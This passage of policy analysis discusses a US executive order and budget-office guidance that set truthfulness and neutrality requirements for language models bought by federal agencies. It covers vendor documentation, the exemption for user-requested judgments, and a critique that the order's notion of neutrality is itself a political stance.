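The US government has tried to settle part of this through its purchasing rules. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House summary from June 2026, describes a July 2025 order as keeping models with "ideological biases or social agendas" out of federal use. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. The models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

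In December 2025, the White House budget office required agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and get enough documentation from vendors to judge compliance, such as the acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the vendor trained and tested the model, and guidance for users. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Vendors do not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The July order also provides for contracts that charge a vendor for decommissioning its model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles.

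The documentation would help an examiner, especially when a new model version changes a list. The order also sensibly targets judgments that a vendor builds in without the user's knowledge. It exempts partisan or ideological judgments that the user's prompt asks for or that the user can readily see.

That exception exempts most of the tools that federal agencies have used to pick rules, contracts and grants. DOGE wrote the criteria for HUD's tool, so a model that fully complied with the order could apply them. Tenants protected by a deleted rule would have no right under the order to see the prompt. Using ChatGPT to review the humanities grants would also have been allowed, because the person who ran the review asked the question himself, although the court held the government responsible for the answers.

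The order's idea of neutrality is also a policy stance. It names DEI as an example of dogma and gives no example from the other side. People who agree on every fact about a diversity programme can still disagree about whether DEI is dogma, and a later president could replace it with a different example. Vendors might then adjust their models to keep their contracts, which could change the meaning of a word like "discriminatory" in hundreds of prompts that no agency had edited. An agency would catch this only if it had kept its old results and reran the same cases.
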